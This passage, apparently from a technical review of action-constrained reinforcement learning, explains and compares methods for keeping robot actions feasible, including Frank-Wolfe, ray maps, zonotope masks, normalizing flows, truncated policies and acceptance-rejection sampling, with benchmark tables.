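Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability that an episode starts in the least likely starting state, $L$ measures how quickly the gradient of the return can change, and $D_s$ is the largest distance between two feasible actions, which is 2.5 m/s in the robot's box. Steps shrink as the policy approaches a solution, which removes the jumping that a fixed rate causes.

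If rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the action, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy never gets worse in any state from one iteration to the next, and that

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \sum_s g_k(s)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2 L D_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^3 \mu_{\min}^2},$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest $D_s$. Since the sum is finite, the gaps must go to zero. The smallest combined gap in the first $T$ iterations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

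The policy converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy. The bound also has constants too large to be much help in estimating how long training takes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $2/(1-\gamma)^3$ alone is two million. The proof doesn't cover the neural version, where the critic is an estimate, the step size is fixed, and a single gradient step only moves the network towards its targets.

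### Experiments with Frank-Wolfe

Lin and colleagues compared their method with three versions of DDPG. Two use the mixed design described above, one with projection only and one with an added reward penalty for the distance. The third uses an optimisation layer. The tasks were to distribute shared bicycles over three or five stations, to set the data rates of three flows in a communications network whose links carry at most 50 packets per second, and to control two simulated robots. The two-joint arm had to keep its torques within the disc described above, and the six-joint running robot HalfCheetah had to keep $\sum_i |w_i a_i|$, the total of its joints' absolute powers, at or below 20. The table shows average returns over the last ten evaluations of five runs. The three-station task used the tabular version.

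| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection only | Projection and penalty | Optimisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, 3 stations | −1,673 | −2,255 | −2,308 | not tested |
| Bicycles, 5 stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Communications network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Two-joint arm | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

Frank-Wolfe ranked first on every task. On HalfCheetah, it proposed infeasible actions on only 3% of steps, while PPO, TRPO and SAC with a projection did so on more than 75%. In the communications network, the reward penalty brought proposals back to the feasible set in only some runs.

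The five-station task provides the most direct evidence for the zero-gradient problem. During training, Lin and colleagues measured the gradient at the proposed action, before the optimisation layer projects it, and at the executed action, after the projection. The gradient at the executed action was never zero, but the gradient at the proposed action was close to zero at most steps, and the policy hardly learned anything.

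The returns are weaker evidence against optimisation layers. The layer was so slow that Lin and colleagues updated its actor only once every 50 steps, but they limited the other methods this way only on the communications network. On the remaining tasks, fewer updates may explain some of the layer's poor performance. The other two baselines used an unsound gradient, and none of the DDPG versions trained its critic on proposals. When Kasaura and colleagues later included a critic trained on proposals, Frank-Wolfe was still the best of the TD3-based methods on the arm, but it had no clear advantage on the walking and running robots.

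## Guaranteeing a feasible action without projection

The executed action has to be feasible, but it doesn't have to be the feasible action nearest to the one the policy proposes. As Kasaura and colleagues point out, a policy can learn to adjust its proposals to whatever correction follows. Another rule can therefore work just as well if it always returns an action in $A(s)$. Some of these rules need no optimisation at each step, and some keep the part of the gradient that projection removes.

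### Maps along a ray

The simplest alternative needs one point $c$ inside the feasible set. It draws a ray from $c$ through the proposed action $u$ and moves the action along this ray. If the constraints are linear, with rows $A_i x \le b_i$, then

$$L = \max_i \frac{A_i(u-c)}{b_i - A_i c}$$

is the distance from $c$ to the proposal, divided by the distance from $c$ to the boundary in the same direction. It is below 1 for proposals inside the set and above 1 for those outside. α-projection, which comes from a 2020 study of security screening, pulls infeasible proposals back to the boundary and leaves feasible ones alone. Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduced, applies a tanh to the distance instead:

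$$P_\alpha(u) = c + \frac{u-c}{\max(1, L)}, \qquad P_{\text{rad}}(u) = c + \frac{\tanh L}{L}\,(u-c).$$

At the round robot's starting point, the permitted velocities form the box $[-1, 0.5] \times [-1, 1]$, whose centre is (−0.25, 0). The proposal (1.0, 0.2) is offset from the centre by (1.25, 0.2), and the boundary ahead is 0.75 from the centre, so $L = 1.25/0.75 \approx 1.67$. α-projection divides the offset by 1.67 and returns (0.5, 0.12). Since $\tanh(1.67) \approx 0.931$, radial squashing stops 93.1% of the way from the centre to the boundary, at about (0.448, 0.112).

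If the proposal moves further out along the same ray, α-projection still returns (0.5, 0.12), so it removes the component of the gradient along the ray. With the critic from the previous section, whose best velocity is (0.2, 0.4), the gradient at (0.5, 0.12) is (−0.6, 0.56). α-projection turns it into about (−0.054, 0.336), which is at right angles to the ray. The policy learns to steer further to the side, but the gradient doesn't move its proposal inwards towards the feasible set. Radial squashing keeps 13% of the component along the ray, so the resulting gradient, about (−0.105, 0.322), also moves the proposal inwards.

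The tanh is never completely flat, so radial squashing keeps some gradient in every direction, though very little may remain for distant proposals. At a proposed velocity of (3.5, 0), $L$ is 5 and only 0.02% of the gradient along the ray passes through.

α-projection still has an advantage over projection to the nearest point at corners, where a whole wedge of proposals has the same nearest point. α-projection merges only proposals on the same ray. If the action has a single component, the ray is the only direction there is, and α-projection is the same as clipping.

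*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces a third map along a ray, called the ray mask. It shrinks the whole box of possible proposals onto the feasible set, proportionally along each ray. The table compares the three maps on one infeasible and one feasible proposal.

| Map | (1.0, 0.2) becomes | (0.4, 0.2) becomes | Gradient kept along the ray at (1.0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
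| α-projection | (0.5, 0.12) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0% |
| Radial squashing | (0.448, 0.112) | (0.275, 0.161) | 13% |
| Ray mask | (0.5, 0.12) | (0.14, 0.12) | 60% |

Radial squashing and the ray mask change feasible proposals as well as infeasible ones. This is not harmful in itself, because the policy can produce a given speed by proposing a higher one.

All three maps require the straight line from $c$ to any feasible action to stay inside the set. Every convex set meets this condition, but a ring doesn't. The set also needs an interior, so it can't be restricted by an equation, such as a fixed fleet total. For linear constraints, Kasaura and colleagues use the centre of the largest ball that fits in the set. Finding this centre takes time, so they store it in the replay buffer with each state.

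A badly placed centre distorts the correction. With $c = (0.4, 0)$, α-projection sends (1.0, 0.2) to about (0.5, 0.033), which removes most of the sideways speed the robot needs to get around the obstacle.

### Linear maps into zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points $c + G\beta$ in which every entry of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The columns of the matrix $G$ are its generators. In the generator mask of Stolz and colleagues, the policy outputs $\beta$ and the robot executes $c + G\beta$. For the round robot's box,

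$$c = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the output (1.0, 0.2) produces the velocity (0.5, 0.2). Every output within the bounds gives a feasible action at the cost of one matrix multiplication. The gradient also survives in every direction as long as the generators span the action space.

However, the set must be symmetric about its centre. The allowed commands for the two motors that share a supply form a square with one corner missing, which is not symmetric, so the designer would have to use a smaller zonotope inside it. The number of generators must also stay the same in every state, because the network's output layer can't change size during training.

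A zonotope needs more generators to fit a curved set more closely, which makes the policy's task harder. Stolz and colleagues limited the length of a walking robot's torque vector. They approximated the six-dimensional ball of allowed torques with a zonotope of 36 generators, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to set six torques. The policy learned less well with this generator mask than with the ray mask. In preliminary runs with 12 generators, the zonotope excluded more of the ball, but the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

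A related method, ConstraintNet, outputs a weighted average of the corners of a polytope. It needs no symmetry, but a polytope can have a huge number of corners. Even a box has 64 corners in six dimensions and about a million in 20.

### Learned maps

When no simple formula fits the feasible set, a neural network can learn the map. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2023), in *FlowPG*, use a normalizing flow, a network whose every step is invertible. One step splits the vector $z$ into two parts. It keeps the first part and shifts and rescales the second by amounts that depend on the first part and the state:

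$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = \big(z_2 - t(z_1, s)\big)\, e^{-k(z_1, s)}.$$

The functions $t$ and $k$ are neural networks. The step is easy to undo because $x_1$ determines $z_1$, which determines the shift and the scale. Several such steps in a row can bend a box into a complicated shape.

The flow trains on samples of feasible actions before reinforcement learning starts. Training adjusts the flow's weights to make these samples as probable as possible when its input is uniform on a box from −1 to 1 (with slightly blurred edges, so that the density is differentiable). During reinforcement learning, the policy outputs a point in this box, and the flow turns it into an action. Brahmanage and colleagues first tried a Gaussian input, but the policy often chose points far from the centre, where the flow returned infeasible actions.

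Collecting the samples can be hard. For the two-joint arm's torque disc, only 3.93% of random torques from the box are feasible, so the samples came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the feasible set and bouncing off its boundary. For bicycle allocations, which are whole numbers with a fixed total, the samples came from a decision diagram that encodes all valid allocations.

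The table shows how well the trained flows covered five feasible sets. The first column of figures is the share of random inputs that produced a feasible action, and the second is the share of feasible actions the flow could reach.

| Task | Feasible outputs | Feasible actions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 99.98% | 97.85% |
| HalfCheetah | 97.25% | 78.01% |
| Hopper | 87.89% | 81.61% |
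| Walker2d | 86.58% | 83.58% |
| Bicycles, 5 stations | 85.56% | 82.35% |

If the flow can't reach a feasible action, the policy can never use it, even if it is the best one. If the flow returns an infeasible action, FlowPG solves a quadratic program to project it onto the feasible set. The replay buffer stores the projected action, but the actor's update uses the flow's raw output. For these actions, as in the mixed design in the previous section, the critic supplies gradients at points it has no data for.

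Tests on random inputs also don't reliably predict how often the flow will produce infeasible actions in training, because the policy chooses the flow's inputs to earn reward. In a later comparison by the same researchers, FlowPG needed a correction on 0.03% of training steps with the arm and 61% with HalfCheetah, which appears to have had the same power limit as in the table.

That comparison belongs to Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which removes the need for feasible samples. The designer only has to provide a function $\text{CV}(a,s)$ that adds up the amounts by which an action breaks its constraints. The flow $f$ trains on random Gaussian inputs $z$ to minimise

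$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\,\text{CV}\big(f(z,s),s\big) - \log\big|\det J_f(z,s)\big|\Big],$$

where $J_f$ is the flow's Jacobian and $\lambda = 1000$. The first term pulls the outputs into the feasible set. Alone, it would let them all shrink to a single feasible point. The determinant measures how much the flow expands a small volume, so the second term spreads the outputs out. The ideal result is uniform inside the set and falls off as $e^{-\lambda\,\text{CV}}$ outside. For the robot's speed limit of 0.5 m/s, an excess of 0.01 m/s would be about 22,000 times less likely than a feasible speed, but an excess of 0.001 m/s only 2.7 times less likely. Even a perfectly trained flow therefore returns some actions just outside the boundary.

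For SAC, the researchers store the policy's outputs $z$ in the replay buffer instead of the actions, so training doesn't have to differentiate through the flow. They approximate the log-density of the action as

$$\log \pi(a|s) \approx \log \mu(z|s) + \tfrac12 \lVert z \rVert^2 + K(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the policy's output. With this approximation, SAC's reward for randomness amounts to a penalty for straying from the standard Gaussian on which the flow trained. When the researchers removed the $\lVert z \rVert^2$ term, the agent struggled to learn and, on all tasks but one, violated constraints more often.

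They also drop $K(s)$ because it is the same for every action in a state. This doesn't affect how the actor chooses between actions. But $K(s)$ depends on the size of the feasible set, so dropping it from the critic's target removes the extra value SAC would give to states with larger feasible sets.

On the eight robot tasks with explicit action constraints, this method's flow needed a correction on 0.01% to 5% of training steps. On the two tasks with non-convex feasible sets, where each correction is slow, needing so few made training more than ten times faster than with the projection-based methods. The final projection still provides the guarantee, which holds only if the constraint is accurate. In two spaceship tasks, where the constraint came from the learned linear model of Dalal and colleagues, 11% and 12% of episodes ended in a violation even after projection.

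### Replacing the action with a backup

A designer who can't describe $A(s)$ may still be able to test a single action. Replacement needs only this test and one backup action that has already passed it. If the round robot's backup is to stand still, it executes the proposal (0.5, 0.2) but replaces (0.51, 0.2) with (0, 0).

The backup must also lead to a state in which another verified backup is available, or the guarantee lasts only one step. Kiemel and Kröger's robot arm meets this requirement with its braking check.

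Replacement restricts learning more than projection does. Every infeasible proposal leads to the same executed action, so the gradient outside the feasible set is zero in all directions, including along the boundary. A deterministic policy that proposes (1.0, 0.2) at the starting point never moves. A random policy can recover, because its occasional feasible proposals earn more reward than standing still.

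In their 2024 paper, Stolz and colleagues tested a different version that replaces an infeasible proposal with a random feasible action. The robot keeps moving and explores the whole feasible set, but the replacement does not depend on the policy's proposal. This worked about as well as their masks on two quadrotor tasks and much worse on the walking robot. There, more than 92% of the torque box was infeasible, so nearly every action executed early in training was random. These results provide little evidence about verified backups, which return the same cautious action each time.

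### Why the probability density matters

An algorithm that treats the correction as part of the environment can use the probability density of the proposed action. If the correction is part of the policy, PPO and SAC need the density of the executed action. PPO uses it to compare how likely an action is under the new and old policies, and SAC uses it to reward the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness.

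If the map is smooth and invertible, the density after it is easy to compute. It equals the density before the map divided by the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant. For radial squashing at (1.0, 0.2), the determinant is about 0.074, so the density rises by a factor of about 13.

Clipping and α-projection have a determinant of zero outside the set, so they pile probability up on the boundary, as in the previous section. If the policy draws $v_x$ from a Gaussian with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the limit is again 0.5, clipping sends 95.2% of draws to the limit. To use α-projection with SAC, Kasaura and colleagues compute one density for the interior and another for the boundary, found by adding up the probability along each ray outside the set. They then add the two entropies. Their relative weighting is arbitrary, because measuring velocity in centimetres per second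 instead of metres per second would change one entropy more than the other. Projection to the nearest point is even harder to handle, because it can collapse a region onto an edge or a corner.

Even with a correct density, SAC with radial squashing did poorly under two of the arm's constraints, one of them the disc $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$. Kasaura and colleagues do not establish why. One possible cause is the entropy target. Common SAC implementations keep the entropy near minus the number of action components, which is −2 for this arm. The most random policy possible on the disc has an entropy of only −1.85, so a policy that meets the target must act almost at random.

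### Truncating the distribution

Truncation avoids the pile of probability on the boundary. It sets the density to zero outside the feasible set and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_A(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{Z} \;\text{ for } a \in A(s), \qquad Z = \int_{A(s)} \pi(a|s)\,da.$$

In the example, $Z$ is 0.048. The truncated speeds average 0.376 m/s, and none of them is at the limit with any special probability.

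$Z$ changes whenever the policy does, and for most sets it has no formula. The 2024 paper by Stolz and colleagues treated it as a constant during training. Suppose the robot draws a speed of 0.45 and this turns out better than average. Because 0.45 is above the truncated average, the policy should raise its mean, and the correct slope of the log-probability is $(0.45 - 0.376)/0.3^2 \approx 0.8$. Treating $Z$ as a constant gives a slope of $(0.45 - 1.0)/0.3^2 \approx -6.1$, which lowers the mean.

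In a plain policy gradient, these errors cancel over many samples, because the missing term is the same for every action in a state and the actions' advantages average to zero. With few samples, they add a lot of noise. PPO also has an error that doesn't average out. If an update moves the mean from 1.0 to 0.9, PPO without $Z$ calculates that a speed of 0.45 has become 74% more likely, when it has actually become 9% less likely. PPO then applies its limit on policy changes to the wrong ratio. SAC overestimates the policy's entropy, because it uses the original Gaussian's value of 0.21 instead of the truncated one's −1.09.

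Stolz and colleagues addressed this in their 2026 paper. If $A(s)$ is a box and the policy draws each component independently, everything has an exact formula. Let $l'$ and $u'$ be the lower and upper bounds of one component, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with $\varphi$ the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. Then

$$Z = \Phi(u') - \Phi(l'), \qquad H = \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) + \log Z - \frac{u'\varphi(u') - l'\varphi(l')}{2Z},$$

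where $H$ is the component's entropy, and the entropies of the components add up.

For other convex sets, they sample from the true set but calculate $Z$ and the entropy as if it were a box. One version uses a large box inside the set, which gives values that are too low, and another uses the smallest box around it, which gives values that are too high. A third combines the two, with a weight of $1/2^d$ on the outer box in $d$ dimensions. On 1,000 random polytopes in each dimension from two to six, the combined estimate of $Z$ had the lowest median error in every dimension. But the fixed weight doesn't suit every set. The two motors' feasible commands have an area of 3.5, while the inner box has 2.25, the outer box 4 and the combination about 2.7, so the outer estimate is the closest if the policy is spread evenly over the box.

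The method extends to non-convex sets that the designer can split into separate boxes. If $w_i$ is the share of the probability in box $i$ and $H_i$ is the entropy within that box, the total entropy is $-\sum_i w_i \log w_i + \sum_i w_i H_i$. The paper's formula omits the $w_i$ before $H_i$, which would overstate the entropy whenever the $H_i$ are positive. The paper's experiments don't include this case.

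### Drawing from a truncated distribution

The easiest way to draw from a truncated distribution is to draw from the original one repeatedly until an action is feasible. In the robot example, only 4.8% of draws are feasible, so each accepted action takes about 21 draws on average. If the mean were 2.0 instead of 1.0, each would take about 3.5 million draws.

The 2024 paper used a random walk called hit-and-run instead. Starting from a feasible point, each step picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction leaves the set, and draws a new point from the truncated density along the line. Stolz and colleagues ran $d^3$ steps per action, or 216 for the walking robot's six torques. This made training about 170 times slower than plain PPO, so they left that combination out of their results.

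The 2026 paper combines rejection sampling with the random walk. It tries up to 100 ordinary draws and starts the walk only if all of them fail. In the 4.8% example, this happens for 0.7% of actions. The combination avoids the extremely long waits of pure rejection sampling. For well-shaped convex sets, the walk's running time grows with the cube of the dimension. The walk isn't available for general non-convex sets, so the paper suggests using a fallback action after too many failed draws, which makes that action more likely than it should be.

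SAC also has to differentiate through the sampling step. The paper writes the action as $a = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard Gaussian truncated to the values that keep $a$ feasible. Its derivative treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, even though the permitted range of $\varepsilon$ depends on $\mu$. In the example, this derivative predicts that raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises the average executed speed by 0.01, but the actual increase is only about 0.0014. For box constraints, the exact sampling formula avoids this error.

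After training, the agent executes its most probable feasible action. For a Gaussian policy, this is the feasible action closest to the mean, with distance measured in standard deviations, so the agent still needs a form of projection at test time.

### Experiments with truncated policies

Stolz and colleagues compared their estimates with the untruncated values on three simulated tasks with PPO and SAC, running each version ten times. In two tasks, an agent had to navigate around several obstacles to a goal, in two or three dimensions. In the third, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to hold its position despite disturbances. They described the feasible sets both as boxes and as general polytopes.

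On both obstacle tasks, agents that used the untruncated density and entropy largely failed to learn with either PPO or SAC. The quadrotor results with boxes were similar. PPO reached its highest return with the exact formulas, which were also among the best versions for SAC. With the untruncated values, PPO failed after some initial progress and SAC never learned.

The exception is PPO on the quadrotor with polytopes, where the untruncated values did slightly better than all three approximations. With SAC on the same task, the untruncated values led to early progress that then stalled.

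The results for boxes are good evidence that correct values help, since nothing else differs between the two versions. For polytopes, accuracy explains only part of the results. The outer box gave the least accurate estimates of $Z$ in three or more dimensions, yet it often led to the highest returns. Stolz and colleagues suggest that very small feasible sets make $Z$ so close to zero that its logarithm becomes numerically unstable, and that overestimating $Z$ slightly helps.

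### Training the policy to need fewer draws

*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) also redraws until an action is feasible, but trains the policy so that most first draws succeed. The method, ARAM, needs only a feasibility test for actions, so the feasible set can have any shape.

ARAM uses every rejected draw as training data. It works with an augmented decision process in which infeasible actions are allowed, but they leave the state unchanged, give a reward of 0, and incur a constant penalty $K$. A feasible action has its usual outcome and no penalty. If the round robot draws (1.0, 0.2) at the starting point, ARAM records the penalty and draws again. The real robot doesn't move, so learning from a rejected action is safe.

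The agent maximises $\lambda_r$ times the reward minus $\lambda_c$ times the penalty, where the two weights add up to 1. Hung and colleagues prove that the best policy of the original problem remains optimal in the augmented one. A deterministic policy that proposes an infeasible action in some state repeats it forever, giving a return of $-\lambda_c K/(1-\gamma)$ from that state. If all rewards are at least zero, no return can be lower, and choosing a feasible action avoids at least one penalty.

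The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that each step towards a goal gives a reward of −1, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda_c = 0.1$ and $K = 0.1$. Being rejected forever is then worth −1, while moving forever is worth −90, so the critic would assign higher values to infeasible actions. The designer can avoid this by shifting and rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

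The augmented process also lets SAC use the ordinary density of its policy without calculating $Z$, because proposals are real actions there. But like the fixed penalties in the previous section, the constant penalty would leave an exact critic flat outside the feasible set. In practice, ARAM relies on the neural network to smooth the critic at the boundary of that set, and on occasional feasible draws.

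Hung and colleagues avoid tuning the two weights by training one policy for all combinations of them. They give the weights to the actor and the critic as an extra input and sample them at random during training. For testing, they set $\lambda_r = 0.9$ and $\lambda_c = 0.1$. On two robots, versions of SAC trained with fixed weights did not achieve both a high reward and a high acceptance rate. Changing $K$ between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference on the two tasks they tested.

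ARAM keeps rejected actions in a separate replay buffer, because early in training they could otherwise crowd out real experience. At first, 20% of each training batch comes from this buffer. The share then falls by a tenth every 10,000 steps, to about 7% after 100,000.

After training, 98% to 100% of draws were feasible on three of the eight tasks: the two-joint arm, the standard hopping robot and the four-legged Ant. The lowest rate was 72%, for bicycles at three stations, which still required only about 1.4 draws per action. The average on HalfCheetah was 78%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 29 percentage points, so at least one policy must have done much worse than average.

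Stolz and colleagues point out that pure rejection sampling has no upper limit on its running time. This is a problem for a robot that has to act every few milliseconds. Hung and colleagues use a projection in their tests to correct any action that is still infeasible.

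## Choosing an enforcement method from the published comparisons

Most papers on action constraints introduce a method and compare it with a few older ones. In 2023, Kasaura and colleagues published the first broad comparison. They ran 13 algorithms, nine based on TD3 and four on SAC, on four simulated robots: a two-joint arm, the three-joint Hopper, and the six-joint Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Of the benchmark's 12 constraints, 11 depend on the state. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times per constraint, with different random seeds. They had some stake in the results, since radial squashing and the SAC versions of both ray maps are their own, but none of these performed best overall.

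### Returns in the benchmark

The table shows average returns for 11 of the algorithms on five constraints. The penalty applies to infeasible proposals, and the ellipse is a torque limit whose shape changes with the arm's elbow angle.

| Algorithm | Arm, torque disc | Arm, ellipse | HalfCheetah, power | Hopper, power and effort | Walker2d, driving power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic on executed actions | −4.65 | 0.35 | 6,062 | 987 | 1,479 |
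| The same, with penalty | 9.90 | 18.51 | 6,759 | 2,245 | 4,694 |
| TD3, critic on proposals | 17.81 | 15.95 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 4,460 |
| The same, with penalty | 19.70 | 18.53 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,898 |
| TD3, Frank-Wolfe | 19.70 | 17.97 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 4,454 |
| TD3, α-projection | 18.46 | 18.34 | 9,165 | 3,260 | 4,071 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 18.76 | 17.79 | 8,736 | 3,251 | 4,341 |
| SAC, critic on proposals | 18.84 | 18.19 | 9,448 | 3,257 | 4,446 |
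| The same, with penalty | 19.45 | 18.49 | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,595 |
| SAC, α-projection | 18.97 | 14.94 | 9,646 | 2,867 | 4,268 |
| SAC, radial squashing | 15.69 | −2.26 | 7,904 | 3,300 | 4,319 |

On HalfCheetah, the best score exceeds the worst by 3,911. Training TD3's critic on proposals instead of executed actions accounts for 2,193 of this, adding the penalty for 220, and switching from TD3 to SAC for 1,498. The four scores have standard errors between 223 and 474, so the gain from the penalty could be chance. The gain from SAC is harder to interpret because each algorithm used settings tuned for the unconstrained robot, and their batch sizes differed (256 samples for SAC, 100 for TD3).

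The choice of method matters most when the constraint excludes most actions. On the small torque disc, TD3 with a critic trained on executed actions failed completely. Under the arm's loosest power limit, the same algorithm scored 17.59, compared with 17.57 without any added constraint.

Kasaura and colleagues recommend trying SAC trained on proposals first, with or without the penalty. Both versions rank in the top three under most constraints and are easy to program. The penalty is worth testing on each task, though, because it lowered SAC's return from 18.78 to 15.82 under the arm's tightest power limit.

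SAC with radial squashing failed on the arm's disc and ellipse constraints. TD3 with radial squashing did well on both, so the failure comes from combining radial squashing with SAC. SAC with α-projection was erratic on the arm. Its average of 14.94 on the ellipse has a standard error of 2.72, which suggests that some of the ten runs failed outright.

Frank-Wolfe tied for first on the disc but scored only 6,213 on HalfCheetah, barely more than TD3 with a critic trained on executed actions. Lin and colleagues had reported 6,513 for Frank-Wolfe and 2,747 for projection alone under the same power limit. Frank-Wolfe scored about the same in both papers, but the projection baseline's score more than doubled, probably because it used TD3 with tuned settings instead of DDPG. A new method's lead in its own paper may therefore come largely from a weak baseline.

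All of the benchmark's scores describe the best policy from each run. Kasaura and colleagues evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps, kept the best version, and tested it again over 50 episodes. The scores therefore don't penalise an algorithm that learns a good policy and then loses it. A designer would also need to run regular test episodes to find the best policy, which may be expensive on a physical robot.

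### Computing time

The benchmark also timed the first 1,000 gradient steps on HalfCheetah, with batches of 1, 16 and 100 samples. Optimisation layers and Frank-Wolfe took the longest, and Frank-Wolfe became much slower as the batches grew. Both solve optimisation problems for every sample in a batch.

The optimisation layers were too slow to train on the three larger robots with the tuned batch sizes, so Kasaura and colleagues reran all the algorithms with batches of 16 on the three constraints that the layer's software accepted. The layer's extra computation gave no consistent advantage. On HalfCheetah, the layer with a penalty scored 7,306, compared with 6,787 for TD3 trained on proposals with a penalty and 7,387 for TD3 with radial squashing. On Walker2d, the layer scored lowest, with 3,292 against 3,767 and 4,013 respectively.

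With SAC, the two ray maps had a runtime overhead of 140–150% compared with SAC trained on proposals with a penalty. Taken literally, this means training took about 2.4 to 2.5 times as long. With TD3, the ray maps performed about as well as optimisation layers and took much less time.

### Flow-based methods

The benchmark didn't measure how often each policy proposed an infeasible action, but later papers did. In *FlowPG*, Brahmanage and colleagues compared their normalizing flow with only two baselines, Frank-Wolfe and DDPG with a projection. FlowPG earned about the same return as Frank-Wolfe on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and a higher return on the arm and on bicycle allocation. It trained two to three times faster than Frank-Wolfe. DDPG with a projection trained even faster but earned a lower return.

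Brahmanage and colleagues (2025) tested the flow that learns from constraint violations on six of the benchmark's constraints and two new, non-convex ones. The table shows the percentage of training steps on which each method proposed an infeasible action. The DDPG and SAC versions learn from proposals and use a penalty.

| Task | DDPG | SAC | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | Constraint-violation flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
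| Arm, torque disc | 82.5 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Arm, torque ring (non-convex) | 98.2 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 24.8 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 73.6 | 46.7 | 9.7 | 61.1 | 5.0 |
| Hopper, power and effort | 42.4 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 53.9 | 2.4 |
| Walker2d, power and effort | 84.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

A high share of infeasible proposals does not imply a low return. On the disc, the DDPG version proposed infeasible torques on 82.5% of steps, yet the corresponding TD3 algorithm tied for the best return in the benchmark. Brahmanage and colleagues also describe their method's returns as comparable to those of the DDPG and SAC versions.

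The comparison equates the figures in the table with the number of solver calls. This is accurate for methods that use the solver only to correct an action before execution. Frank-Wolfe also uses the solver for its policy updates, so the table understates how many solver calls it makes.

Needing fewer corrections doesn't always make training faster. On the convex tasks, the constraint-violation flow usually needed far fewer corrections than the baselines but completed about as many steps per second. It was faster only on the non-convex tasks. The researchers stopped every run after 48 hours, which may have cut some of the slower baselines short.

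When the constraint is approximate, the choice of method can affect safety. In one of the spaceship tasks with a learned limit, 12% of training episodes ended in a violation with the constraint-violation flow, 24% with SAC and 90% with Frank-Wolfe. All three methods corrected their actions to satisfy the same kind of learned limit, so the policies presumably differed in how often they steered the ship into places where the limit was wrong.

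### Acceptance-rejection

Hung and colleagues compared ARAM, their acceptance-rejection method, with four baselines on eight tasks, using five seeds. They report that ARAM learned faster in computing time and mostly needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer solver calls. For two of the robots, the table shows what share of 100 actions drawn at each test step were feasible, and the average time per action in microseconds.

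| Method | Arm, feasible | Arm, time | HalfCheetah, feasible | HalfCheetah, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG on proposals, with penalty | 25% | 71 | 35% | 212 |
| SAC on proposals, with penalty | 93% | 303 | 78% | 254 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 97% | 67 | 97% | 180 |
| FlowPG | 95% | 71 | 78% | 211 |
| Acceptance-rejection | 98% | 45 | 78% | 57 |

Hung and colleagues attribute the short times to fewer solver calls, but the table does not fit this explanation well. On HalfCheetah, the Frank-Wolfe policy needed far fewer corrections than theirs but still took three times as long per action. On the arm, SAC needed far fewer corrections than DDPG but took four times as long. Differences between the programs must explain much of the gap. Even the slowest method took only 0.3 ms per action, about 7% of a time step at 240 decisions per second. For small convex constraints, the time per action is rarely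 a reason to avoid projection.

ARAM was not clearly better than Frank-Wolfe at keeping proposals feasible. Frank-Wolfe had the higher share of feasible actions on four of the eight tasks and the same share on one. On the communications network, ARAM's average return was 13,200, while Lin and colleagues had reported 13,771 for Frank-Wolfe with the same configuration. ARAM's main advantage over Frank-Wolfe is that it needs less computation to train. The penalised DDPG and SAC versions did badly on the network, where at most 4% of their actions were feasible.

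Hung and colleagues also added a projection to FOCOPS, an algorithm designed to keep average cost within a limit. This version received less reward than ARAM on all eight tasks, for example 6,080 against 8,380 on HalfCheetah, and between 16% and 87% of its actions were feasible. Adding a projection to an algorithm that limits average cost is therefore a poor substitute for a method designed for action constraints.

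Scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods, because results for the same baseline differ between papers. Frank-Wolfe's final policy on the arm proposed infeasible actions 3% of the time according to Hung and colleagues, but 22% according to Brahmanage and colleagues. The tasks can't be identical, because returns on the arm are negative in one paper and positive in the other. The bicycle tasks also differ, with a limit of 40 bicycles per station in Hung and colleagues' paper and 35 in the FlowPG paper.

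### Replacement, projection and masking

The benchmark leaves out replacement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares replacement with projection and masking on a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It tests them with TD3, SAC, two versions of PPO, and DQN (an algorithm for discrete actions), using ten seeds for each. All three methods used the same set of safe states, computed in advance from a model with bounded disturbances.

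Every method kept the system safe throughout training, while the unprotected algorithms violated the limits even after their returns had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average return and needed fewer interventions than projection.

With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution, so the program still needed a backup. Moving unsafe actions to the boundary of the safe set also tended to leave few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend against projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive filter.

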